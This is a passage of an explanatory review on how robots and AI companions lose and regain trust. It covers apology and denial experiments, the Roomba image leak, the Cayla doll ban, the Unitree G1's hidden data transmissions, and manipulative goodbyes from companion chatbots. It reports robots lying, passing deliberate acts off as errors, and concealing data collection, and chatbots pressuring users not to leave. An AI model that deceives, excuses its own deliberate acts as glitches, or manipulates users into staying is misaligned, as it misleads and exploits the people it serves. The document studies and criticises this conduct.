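| What Echo said | Players | Froze Echo at the first chance | Mean trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button, then apology | 21 | 3 (14%) | 3.54 |
| Wrong button, then denial | 21 | 6 (29%) | 2.73 |
| Cheer, then apology | 20 | 6 (30%) | 2.88 |
| Cheer, then denial | 20 | 12 (60%) | about 3.2 |

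(The counts come from the published percentages. The last trust score is calculated from the other averages in the paper.)

The players who retaliated most had heard Echo celebrate freezing them and then insist that it had kept its promise, but they did not trust it least. Trust differed significantly only between the group that heard about the wrong button and got an apology, which trusted Echo most, and the two groups with the lowest scores. Sebo and colleagues suggest that players froze Echo as an immediate, visceral response but had time to calm down before they filled in the questionnaire. By the second power-up, players who had heard the cheer were no longer significantly more likely to freeze Echo than those who had heard about the wrong button.

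Even the most trusting group scored below the middle of the scale. But nobody rated Echo before it broke its promise, and no group played against an Echo that kept its promise, so the scores can't show how much trust Echo lost.

### Paying to get even

Freezing Echo earned players 58 points on average, while blowing up the asteroids earned them 90. Players who took revenge therefore gave up about 32 points, or roughly three asteroids' worth. Many of those who froze Echo at the first opportunity said they were retaliating, and one wanted to get back at it "for lying to me".

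Some of the freezing may have been tactical, though, because it also stopped Echo from scoring for 15 seconds. Players could not know the average value of each choice. Most said that strategy had influenced them, whatever they chose.

Fifty of the 82 players never froze Echo, 12 did it once and then stopped, and 11 did it every time. The game gave them no way to drop Echo or swap it for another opponent, so these figures show how people punish a partner they can't leave, not how many would have left. A player who froze Echo once and then went back to shooting asteroids may have felt that was punishment enough and been content to carry on, while one who froze it three times might have preferred to leave.

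Twenty players felt that they had promised Echo in return not to freeze it, and some had said so aloud. Even though Echo broke its own promise, 18 of the 20 never froze it, compared with 32 of the other 62, and they also trusted it more. Sebo and colleagues think these may simply have been trusting people. But if making a promise to a robot does bind people to it, a user who has made commitments to a companion robot may be slow to turn against it.

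Being surer that a robot has lied does not necessarily make people more inclined to punish it. Players agreed most strongly that Echo had lied (6.5 out of 7) when they heard the cheer and then the apology, because the apology confirmed that it had broken its promise. Agreement was only 5.05 among those who heard the cheer and then the denial, yet twice as many of them froze Echo.

### Why people forgive mistakes more easily

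Sebo and colleagues based their experiment on earlier research about trust between people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to act as hiring managers and watch an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's tax return incorrectly, either through ignorance of the rules or on purpose. The accountant either apologised or denied it. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology when the accusation was ignorance, but more after a denial when it was dishonesty.

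The explanation is that people weigh good and bad evidence differently when they judge competence and integrity. A good cook sometimes burns dinner, so people can't infer much from one burnt dinner, but a superb meal is good evidence of skill because it is hard to produce by luck. For honesty, bad evidence counts more. Even a thief behaves honestly on most days, so one honest day is weak evidence of integrity, but people assume that an honest person would not steal at all, so a single theft seems enough to show that someone is dishonest.

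An apology admits guilt and also suggests that the person will behave better in future. Admitting a mistake does little harm to trust, since competent people make mistakes too, but admitting a dishonest act confirms that the person lacks integrity. Researcher Kurt Dirks explains in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that people then give the breach more weight than any later show of repentance.

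By this reasoning, a year of correct reminders is good evidence that the grandmother's robot can manage her tablets. Its pleasantness at breakfast is much weaker evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal robot could be just as pleasant, and evidence that it transmitted even one conversation could outweigh a year of pleasant breakfasts.

Denial helps only while there is some doubt about guilt. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues also found that when evidence of guilt emerged later, people trusted an accused person who had apologised more than one who had denied it. If the daughter already has proof of what the robot sent to its maker, a denial would probably make things worse.

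Evidence about denials by robots is mixed. After the cheer, Echo's trust scores were higher with a denial than with an apology, as had been found with people, but the difference was not significant, and the denial also provoked the most retaliation. In other experiments with robots, apologies worked better than denials after integrity violations, the opposite of the result with the accountant.

In a laboratory experiment on trust between people, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006, *Promises and Lies*) found that trust damaged by untrustworthy behaviour recovered when people then saw a consistent series of trustworthy actions. When deception accompanied the same behaviour, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same series of trustworthy actions. A promise to change usually sped up recovery but was less effective after deception.

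"Never" here means within one laboratory study, and people might recover more trust over months. But because the untrustworthy behaviour was the same in both cases, the comparison suggests that the deception itself caused the lasting loss of trust. If the same is true of robots, the breakfast robot's maker could stop the transmissions, apologise and behave perfectly from then on, and the grandmother might still trust it less than if it had transmitted her conversations openly.

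### The police who were not there

Echo's most successful excuse was that it had hit the wrong button. This was false, because the researchers had programmed Echo to freeze the player. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), an experiment with a simulated car, Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard found a similar advantage for an apology that hid the intention to deceive.

They recruited 341 people online and 20 in person. On-screen text told drivers that they were rushing a friend to hospital and that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robot assistant said that its sensors had detected police ahead, and advised them to stay under 20 miles an hour. This was external state deception, because there were no police. At the end of the drive, the text revealed this and had the driver ask the assistant why it had given false information. The assistant gave one of five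 replies:

- A basic apology that admitted the lie: "I am sorry that I deceived you."
- An emotional apology, in which it said it was sorry from the bottom of its heart and begged forgiveness for the deception.
- An apology with an explanation. It had thought the driver was too upset to drive safely, and had judged that a lie was the best way to slow them down.
- A bare "I am sorry", with no mention of deception.
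- No apology at all, only a statement that they had arrived.

None of the replies fully restored trust. The bare "I am sorry" repaired it best, and the explanation worked best among the replies that admitted the lie.

Rogers suggests that people assume false information from a robot is a system error, and that the bare apology takes advantage of this. In the terms used for the accountant, it lets drivers treat an integrity violation as a competence violation, for which apologies work well. Drivers could not do this when the apology admitted the deception.

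Drivers could discover the deception in two stages. All of them learned that the warning was false, but only those who heard an admission learned from the assistant that it had misled them on purpose. Similarly, if a family finds that their robot at home has been recording at night and the maker apologises for "an issue with the microphone", they know what the robot did but may never learn why.

The lie also affected how people drove. Nine of the 20 in-person participants did not speed despite the emergency, and a common reason was that they thought the robot knew more about the situation than they did. Overall, people were 3.5 times more likely to keep to the speed limit when a robotic assistant advised them.

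The assistant could at least claim to have lied for the driver's safety, while a robot that secretly gathered material for advertisers would have a much less appealing explanation. Rogers's later dissertation on robots that lie to benefit others, *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You* (2024), starts from the observation that people sometimes lie to help each other and that robots designed to learn from them may do the same.

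Andres Rosero, who led the study of Alex, Maria and Anita's robots, had earlier written a three-page conference paper on robots that justify their deceptions, *Using Justifications to Mitigate Loss in Human Trust* (2023). *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* suggests why justifications work even on people who disagree with the robot: they blame it for the particular act but still think it can make trustworthy decisions in general. It would be hard for them to think so if the robot had been deciding in somebody else's interest.

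### An honest account of a bad choice

A robot can also lose trust by telling the truth. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues sent 44 students on two simulated military missions with a virtual partner who led the way and warned them about hidden explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. Nobody was hurt, but the partner had to explain what had happened.

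On one mission, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had exposed the student to danger. Students rated its ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity on five-point scales. Ability roughly corresponds to performance trust, and the other two to moral trust.

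| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explanation about the weak sensor restored students' ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity almost completely, and of its ability in part. After hearing the explanation about the quickest route, students rated the partner's ability somewhat higher, but its benevolence even lower than they had just after the explosion. The pattern was the same for human and robot partners.

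The partner had been putting speed ahead of the student's safety, and the student learned this only after the explosion. The partner had not lied or broken a promise. This case is closer to a concealed objective than Echo's broken promise is, although the students knew that the mission was supposed to be quick as well as thorough.

In their written answers, some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. This makes sense when the partner is a soldier carrying a device, but they also did it when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. A company that blames a faulty component may benefit from the same tendency.

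Students also rated their willingness to take the partner on another mission. For the robot, the average was 3.2 out of 5 after the weak-sensor explanation and 2.5 after the quickest-route explanation; for the human, it was 2.8 and 2.5. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference, but with only 44 participants, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Students clearly liked the partner less after the quickest-route explanation, so there is much stronger evidence that they disliked the partner's choice than that they wanted to stop working with the partner.

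Moral trust can recover at least partly within a single session. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), volunteers on a Danish university campus filled in a trust questionnaire, the MDMT, after each stage of an encounter with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall. A staged breach of trust significantly lowered moral trust but not performance trust. Overall trust rose again after the robot tried to repair it.

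### How many apologies people will accept

In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert review studies of apologies, denials, explanations and promises by robots. They describe this literature as fragmented, and its results are mixed. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests several possible reasons, including the timing of the repair, the severity of the breach, how human the robot seems and how often it has let people down before.

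Repeated violations are especially relevant to a robot that has deceived its user for a year. Esterwood and Robert tested the four strategies on a robot that kept breaking trust. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), none of them fully repaired belief in the robot's integrity or returned trust to its original level, although the next violation may have come too soon for trust to recover. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as violations accumulate. It also says that trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise it made to repair trust than after simpler repairs. It is therefore risky for a robot to say "It won't happen again" unless its maker can guarantee it.

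Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, asked people directly whether they would carry on with a robot that had failed. Thirty students worked with a robotic dog on two tasks based on building work. In one, it fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in the store. In each task it succeeded once and then failed once, through error rather than deception. It then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

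Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

After the first failure and apology, 27 of the 30 students (90 per cent) said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. After the second, 19 (63 per cent) said so.

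The two trust scores after the apologies differ by less than four points, but willingness to continue fell by 27 percentage points, so most of this change does not show in the trust scores. Perhaps people treat a first failure as bad luck and a second as a pattern, even if they still feel fairly positive about the robot. Some who refused to continue pointed out that it had made two errors in two simple tasks.

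Students who said no were only answering a question. A refusal after the first task apparently did not end anyone's session, since the averages cover all 30 students throughout. The study also had no group whose robot failed without apologising, so some of the recovery may have happened because time passed.

The apology mostly improved how people felt about dealing with the robot. Ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s after the brick delivery, while ratings of its competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. Naderi and colleagues also compared the five students who had been most optimistic about robots beforehand with the five most pessimistic. Among the pessimists, the first apology lowered trust further, and several said they would prefer immediate action to an apology on a noisy building site. With five people in each group, this is only weak evidence that apologies can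 irritate some users.

### Friendly robots that make mistakes

A robot's manner may also affect whether people see its behaviour as a fault or an offence. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues studied how 50 men reacted to errors by Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, while the rest met one that said the same things without moving.

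In the study described in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man chatted with Pepper and then made decisions with it, such as which object would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the man changed his mind. The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its suggestions with bad logic. The men also answered questions about trust, gave saliva samples and wore a forehead sensor that measured brain activity.

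Trust fell sharply in both groups, and Pepper lost more than half its influence over their decisions. Brain regions that people use to work out what others intend were also more active during the expressive Pepper's errors. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose during the errors, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less. Topoglu and colleagues think the hormone may have been a sign of vigilance.

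*Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up* (2026), an article by four of the researchers, has a stronger title than its contents support. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues say that errors reduced both trust in the robot, Pepper, and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. The clearest difference was in how the participants' brains handled the errors, and the analysis linking brain activity, oxytocin, trust and influence was exploratory. All the participants were men, and Pepper was rude and illogical, not deceitful.

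Still, the results suggest a problem for companion robots. If a friendly manner leads people to treat an error as a breach of social rules, they may see it less as a competence violation and more as an integrity violation, which is harder to repair. A companion that had been deceiving its user would have even less chance of passing the deception off as a glitch. However, Rogers's drivers seem to have been ready to assume an error, and their assistant communicated only through text. An experiment that gave the same false warning through an expressive robot could test whether friendliness makes people less willing to assume an error. Ayaz and colleagues say they next want to study whether a robot can repair trust by admitting its error, apologising or signalling good intent.

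### When an apology works too well

Research on trust repair usually counts restored trust as a success. But if the breakfast robot is still sending conversations to its maker, the grandmother would be better off distrusting it, and a persuasive apology could lead her to keep a robot she ought to send back.

There is some evidence for this worry. Echo earned the most trust with a false excuse, and the driving assistant did best by leaving out that it had lied. The robotic dog's apology improved its image as a pleasant partner more than its image as a reliable one. Some students who would still work with it after two failures said that its apology and its clear acknowledgement of the mistake justified one more try. At the time of the apology, none of these robots had yet done anything to show that it would behave better. (Echo did pass up a second chance to freeze the player in round 8, before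 the players rated their trust.)

Sebo and colleagues question whether designers should be allowed to use such methods. A robot that claims a deliberate act was an error deceives its user a second time, and the earlier research on people suggests that trust will fall further if the user finds out. That risk may do little to deter a company that expects never to be caught.

Researchers often answer the objection by saying that trust should be calibrated, meaning that people should trust a robot as much as it deserves. George Mason University's account of the Pepper study makes this point, and so do Kox and colleagues, who regard a fall in trust as a sensible response to learning how a partner behaves. By that standard, the explanation about the quickest route succeeded, because students learned that their partner would put the mission before their safety and lowered their opinion of its benevolence.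 By contrast, after the lie about the police, a driver who heard only "I am sorry" could go on trusting the assistant without knowing that it was prepared to lie.

Kox and colleagues add that too little trust is a problem, because people then miss out on a useful robot's benefits. The grandmother may need hers to remind her to take her tablets. If its maker explained what the robot had sent and to whom, and let her turn the transmission off, she could reasonably decide to keep it, perhaps without forgiving anyone.

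She would have difficulty checking that the transmission had really stopped. In the research by Schweitzer and colleagues, people rebuilt trust by watching how the other party behaved, but a robot that has stopped sending recordings looks the same as one that hasn't. Naderi and colleagues recommend that robots which report information support their apologies with evidence, such as photographs and time-stamped logs. For a home robot, that evidence might be a record of everything it has transmitted, which someone other than the maker could inspect.

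Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to measure whether an apology makes people willing to use a robot again. In the experiment proposed in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, a simulated warehouse robot will make a minor or serious error and then apologise, either plainly or with a joke. They expect the joke to restore more trust than the plain apology after a minor error, but to lose that advantage or backfire after a serious one. Even if the joke also makes people more willing to use the robot again, it gives them no information about whether the robot is likely to repeat the error.

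## Home robots and toys found to be recording or sending data

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures taken by robot vacuum cleaners had ended up on social media. The robots were test versions of iRobot's Roomba, and the people testing them at home knew the robots were filming. Nearly a dozen testers still felt misled, according to the magazine's follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

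Cases that people often call spying can involve different failings. A company may deliberately conceal that its product collects data. It may disclose the collection so poorly that users don't understand what they have agreed to. Or it may leave a security flaw that lets outsiders reach data it never meant to share. Deliberate concealment fits Danaher's definition of deception, but a security flaw does not because, like the faulty temperature sensor, it serves no further purpose. The difference also matters for trust, since people tend to forgive incompetence more easily than dishonesty.

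### From the bathroom to Facebook

iRobot wanted to teach its vacuum cleaners to recognise obstacles, which takes a great many pictures in which a person has marked what each object is. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023), Eileen Guo, who investigated the leak for MIT Technology Review, describes the route the pictures took. The test robots sent them to iRobot's servers. iRobot shared them with service providers such as Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires gig workers to label data. In 2020, workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of them in online groups, and the magazine later obtained the screenshots.

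Guo says the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very unlike those in Venezuela, and weren't trying to invade anyone's privacy. One picture showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy of about eight or nine. The picture of the woman was marked with a note that workers shouldn't label it because it was there only for context. Guo took this as a sign that iRobot saw nothing wrong with contractors looking at it.

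Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, replied in a LinkedIn post, *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. He wrote that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees, not from customers, and that each test robot carried a neon green sticker warning of video recording. He blamed the labelling company for the leak and said iRobot was ending its relationship with it. He said iRobot had alerted the people affected, but the testers who contacted the magazine had received no notice.

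### What the testers had signed

Half a dozen testers gave the magazine similar versions of an agreement, about 1,300 words long, that let iRobot use their video, images and audio for purposes including machine learning. iRobot promised in it to vet outside companies and bind them to strict confidentiality. In the agreements the testers shared, iRobot did not explicitly state that other people would look at the images. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests which collect images for labelling have specific terms, but the company would not show the magazine its agreements.

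Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, expected people to look at some of the pictures but not nearly so many. He called what happened "a violation of trust". Another tester, B, had only glanced at the agreement because he wanted a free product, but he still expected some protection for his data. Igor, who works in IT at a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly but objected to how it had protected the data, since a contractor had been able to export it.

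For most of these testers, the trouble was poor disclosure followed by careless handling. The camera was no secret, unlike the one in Alex's rental house, but many testers had not understood who would be watching. MIT Technology Review describes Greg and others as feeling "dismayed and betrayed", though these are the reporter's words. The testers had come forward themselves, so their complaints can't show how common the feeling was among all participants.

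The testers' behaviour can't show whether they would have given up the robot, because iRobot did not let them keep it. Anyone who took part in 2019 or 2020 would have returned theirs long before hearing of the leak. At least one tester liked the robot so much that he later bought one, but the article does not say whether he kept it. Greg's advice to potential buyers was "I just wouldn't buy one, flat out". One angry commenter under Angle's post was glad to have decided against an iRobot, but this was not a case of an owner giving one up.

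The magazine gives no figures for returns or sales. Even if all ordinary customers had kept their Roombas, that would be little evidence of forgiveness, because the leaked pictures had not come from their homes. iRobot told Marketplace that the model on sale immediately deleted any picture in which it detected a person.

### The doll that Germany told parents to destroy

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll marketed as a child's friend. It connected by Bluetooth to an app, which sent children's speech to Nuance, an American speech-recognition company. On 17 February 2017, Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced that it had banned the doll as a concealed surveillance device.

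The ban rested on section 90 of the German Telecommunications Act, which covers objects that pass for something else, or for an everyday item, and are particularly suitable for secretly listening to people or taking pictures of them. Because the law depends on what an object looks like and can do, the regulator did not have to prove that anyone had spied on a child or that the manufacturer, Genesis Toys, had intended to. In the Bundesnetzagentur's podcast *Was, wenn der Teddy explodiert?* (2025), the agency's head of market surveillance said that parents had not known the doll could "theoretically" be used for spying.

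Parents must have known that the Cayla doll could hear, because it answered questions. In *Germany Bans 'My Friend Cayla' Doll Over Spying Concerns*, Nelson (2017) describes an advertisement in which girls ask the doll questions and marvel that it understands them. It was less obvious that the doll sent their speech straight to the internet. The regulator's spokesman told Nelson that this was the problem, and that recording alone would not have been. Nuance said it did not share the doll's voice data with marketers. Cayla was legally a concealed listening device, but this does not establish that anyone designed it to deceive families.

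The doll also had a security flaw. *Cayla, the connected doll, is a spy and must be destroyed* (Marketplace, 2017) reports that a security researcher hacked it in 2015, and that others found a phone with the right app could connect to it from 50 feet away. A stranger outside the house might have been able to talk to the child. *Regulator tells parents to destroy 'spy' doll* (Conradis, 2017) reports that experts said the manufacturer had still not fixed the flaw two years later. The doll's European distributor called it perfectly safe when used according to the instructions.

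German law treated hidden listening functions and security flaws separately. In the Bundestag's *Datenschutz im Kinderzimmer* (2019), written answers to members of parliament, the government explained that section 90 gives the regulator no power to deal with security risks. The members had asked about one company's smartwatches for children, which could expose the locations of several thousand children. The government agreed that the watches were poorly protected against hackers. But the regulator had tested a number of the company's models and found no listening function, so it could not act against them as it had against Cayla.

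The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, told parents to destroy the doll. Marketplace reported that parents had to send in a certificate signed by a waste-management company, and that they risked two years in prison and a fine of about $26,500 if they kept the doll. But the agency said it planned no proceedings against parents, had not asked distributors to identify buyers and did not intend to. Prosecutors would decide case by case whether anyone had committed a crime.

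The German state ended legal sales of the dolls but left it largely to parents to get rid of the ones they already had. Neither the announcement nor the 2019 answers give the number of dolls destroyed, and without buyers' names the regulator had no list to check who had complied. Parents who destroyed a doll may have been obeying the law rather than reacting to a betrayal.

Refunds would be better evidence. EPIC's *German Agency Tells Parents to Destroy "My Friend Cayla" Dolls* (2017) says that toy shops across Europe had withdrawn Cayla and were offering parents their money back, but not how many accepted. The Norwegian Consumer Council reported that Walmart and Toys "R" Us stopped selling the doll in the United States. Sales in those shops must have fallen, but only because of the retailers' decision, not their customers'. Nelson found that many shops elsewhere still stocked it.

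The regulator's spokesman said children could keep playing with Cayla once someone had removed the surveillance electronics. When Nelson asked whether that would make the doll boring, the spokesman laughed and said the agency was not glad about it. A family that did this would have ended the data collection but kept the doll, so counts of returned or destroyed dolls would not have included it.

### A status report every five minutes

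In September 2025, security researchers examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1 connected to servers in China within seconds of starting up and then sent them data about its own condition every five minutes, without its users' knowledge or consent.

The researchers captured the outgoing data with software running on the robot. Because the connection was encrypted, an owner could not have read what the robot was sending by watching it or its network traffic. This makes it hard for owners to react at all, since a robot can keep sending data without ever revealing it, unlike the pool hustler, who eventually has to play well to win.

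Researchers showed that the G1 sent information about its own state, and argued that it could be used to send sound, images and maps of a building. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* calls such robots "Trojan horses" and mobile surveillance systems, which suggests more certainty about what the G1 sent than the evidence supports. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a related paper, found that the robot's microphones continuously passed sound to other parts of its software without notifying people nearby. But the paper says its limited inspection of the outgoing data could not confirm surveillance through this or other channels.

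The purpose of the status reports is also uncertain. Companies can use such reports to find faults and plan updates, and the G1 received its software updates over the same connection. If users didn't know about the reports, the robot had a concealed skill in the sense used here, but that doesn't prove it had a concealed objective such as espionage. Both papers are technical studies of the machine, so they provide evidence about its data but not about whether owners unplugged or returned it.

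Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the robots, made by Ecovacs, anonymise user data before uploading them. A reader pointed to a 2020 blog post about Ecovacs, which explained that its robots ran their image-recognition model offline to protect privacy. Both statements can be true, since a robot can recognise a shoe without the internet and still send pictures to improve the next version. But a buyer who had read only the blog post might reasonably have thought that no pictures left the house.

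### Why people give up robots that have not deceived them

If many owners had abandoned one of these products, some of them would have done so even without discovering that it recorded or sent data. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and has to do something relevant to their lives for them to keep using it.

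*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2018), by the same researchers, follows 21 participants who agreed to interviews. Their robot was Karotz, an internet-connected rabbit 30 centimetres high that read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. The number of people interviewed fell steadily:

| Time | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before the robot arrived | 21 |
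| Day of arrival | 21 |
| Two weeks after | 18 |
| One month after | 17 |
| Two months after | 13 |
| Six months after | 7 |

Fourteen participants, two-thirds of the total, had left the study by the end. The researchers say that some people stopped using the robot early and that those who rejected it had left the study by the two-month interviews. But they do not say that all 14 had given up the robot, and some may have tired of being interviewed, so the table is only a rough guide to how quickly people stopped using the robot.

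The interviews suggest that people tired of the robot for reasons unrelated to deception. Some applications didn't seem to work, and one man found the robot noisy at night until he learned to silence it. After a month or two, it no longer surprised its users. A student who was still taking part at six months compared it to a toy and said that "at a certain point it becomes boring".

Six of the 13 people still in the Karotz study after two months had dropped out by the sixth month, although there was no scandal. If news of a hidden microphone in the robot had broken at two months, the same dropouts would have looked like a strong reaction to betrayal.

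To measure the effect of a scandal, researchers would need to compare the robot's owners with another group, such as owners of a similar robot that nobody had accused of anything. If 60 out of 100 owners gave up the first robot and 46 out of 100 gave up the second over the same months, the scandal might account for about 14 of the 60. Some of those 14 might have felt betrayed, while others might have feared hackers or accepted a refund on something they hardly used. Researchers would have to ask owners why they left to tell these reasons apart.

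Researchers can record whether users actually give up a robot. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares people who decided to keep a companion robot called Hyodol after four months with people who decided to return it. Returns are much stronger evidence of whether users leave than ratings of their willingness to continue. If some participants in such a study learned about an undisclosed data transfer halfway through, researchers could see whether they returned the robot more often than the rest.

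People sometimes keep a robot they no longer use. *The robot that stayed* is a follow-up study of families who kept a social robot after it had "retired", partly because they were attached to it and partly because of what it had come to stand for. Researchers who measured loyalty only by ownership would have counted these families as loyal users.

### What keeps a robot in the house

People who discover something bad about a robot they already use also have a reason to play it down. De Graaf and colleagues draw on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and behaviour conflict. A user who learns of a good reason not to have the robot can remove the discomfort by giving it up or by finding reasons to keep it. De Graaf and colleagues add that people become more willing to overlook a technology's shortcomings as they get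 used to it.

Their own interviews hardly test this, because nobody had given the participants any alarming news about Karotz, so they had little to explain away. Of the 1,663 experiences coded, the share that involved looking for confirmation of the decision to have the robot rounds to zero.

Mentions of emotional attachment rose from 2 per cent of the coded experiences at two months to 8 per cent at six. People may have grown fonder of the robot, or those who were less fond of it may have already left. Most of those who remained said they valued its company more than its practical uses. This doesn't quite fit the conclusion from the larger group that usefulness keeps people in the long run, but with only seven people left, it may not mean much. A user who has become attached to a robot loses more by sending it back than one who only wanted it for weather forecasts.

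Users may also find it hard to give up a robot's practical benefits. In a pilot study of Hyodol, older adults took their medication more reliably and had fewer symptoms of depression after using the robot, though the study had no control group. If these benefits are real, a user who returned the robot over a privacy scandal would lose them. Users may even want a feature that sounds alarming. One man who lived alone regularly used Karotz's camera to check on his home while he was at work.

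The price of a device can also discourage owners from getting rid of it, especially when nobody offers a refund. Cayla cost £75 in Britain in 2014 (Solomon, 2017, *Germany Is Telling Parents to Destroy Dolls that Might Be Spying*). A parent who threw the doll away without claiming a refund would lose that money and might have to buy the child something else. The Roomba testers had no such reason to keep their robots, because the machines belonged to iRobot and the testers had received gift cards of $30 to $120 for running them.

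An owner who wants to replace a robot may also struggle to find one she can trust more. The Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, a privacy guide for buyers, quotes a review of one Roomba model that had found "no issues of any kind", then expresses disappointment over the leaked pictures. CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, reports other makers' answers in *What your robot vacuum knows about you*. Dreame said it might share user data with other companies for storage or customer services. Some makers said they shared no consumer information, and some didn't reply. An owner could choose a company that claims to share nothing, but she would have to take its word for it when she has just lost trust in another company.

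Many people in these homes don't get to decide whether to accept the device or get rid of it. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, told MIT Technology Review that one tester had to consent for everyone in the household. The boy in the leaked picture could not have signed an agreement with iRobot, and the robot was not his to return. Parents owned the Cayla doll, but it was the child who had befriended it, so throwing the doll away may show that the parents were worried but not whether the child felt betrayed.

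## Companions and chatbots with hidden aims: when users can simply leave

Someone who no longer trusts a chatbot can cancel the subscription or delete the account, often in less than a minute. They have no hardware to return, and a rival chatbot is usually free to try. The company's servers also record what each user does and when, so researchers with access to those records could count departures without asking users whether they plan to leave.

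The records don't always show whether someone has left, though. A user may close a chat just for the night, and someone who hasn't opened an app for a month may come back. Cancelling or deleting is clearer evidence, but companies can make even that awkward. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research on platforms that made people confirm a deletion by email or allowed it only from a desktop computer.

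Findings about chatbots may also not apply to physical robots. Giving up a robot costs more money and takes more effort, so people probably leave chatbots more readily. A robot can follow its owner into the bedroom, and it may do physical work that the owner would miss. If a chatbot types "No, you're not going", the user can close the window, but the same words from a robot with arms might be frightening.

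### Goodbyes that ask the user to stay

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. De Freitas and colleagues studied how these chatbots respond when a user tries to end a conversation. They first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot, and found farewells in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was highest, at more than half, among people who had exchanged the most messages.

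The researchers then had a language model pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- telling users that they are leaving too soon
- hinting at something they will miss if they go
- implying that the chatbot will suffer without them
- pressing them to answer a question
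- carrying on as if they had not said goodbye
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing their arm

On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4 per cent) contained at least one tactic. PolyBuzz (59 per cent) and Talkie (57 per cent) had the highest rates, followed by Replika (31 per cent), Character.ai (26.5 per cent) and Chai (13.5 per cent). The most common tactic, telling users they were leaving too soon, made up about a third of the manipulative replies, and physical restraint made up 13 per cent.

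Flourish, the sixth app, used none of the tactics. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, because Flourish is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health and sold no premium extras. Commercial pressure may well explain why Flourish differed from the other five apps, but it doesn't explain how those five ranked. Replika carried no advertising, yet it used the tactics at more than twice the rate of Chai, which did carry advertising and had the lowest rate of the five.

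A line such as "I exist solely for you" suggests a need that the software doesn't have, which makes it superficial state deception. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, put explicit claims of feelings and desires at the top of a four-level scale and consider them acceptable only in rare cases, such as life-or-death situations. The line may also serve a concealed objective, since a company that sells subscriptions and advertising earns more when people keep talking. But De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether designers had planned these replies or even knew about them. Training could have produced them without anyone intending it.

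### Another minute today, or gone next month

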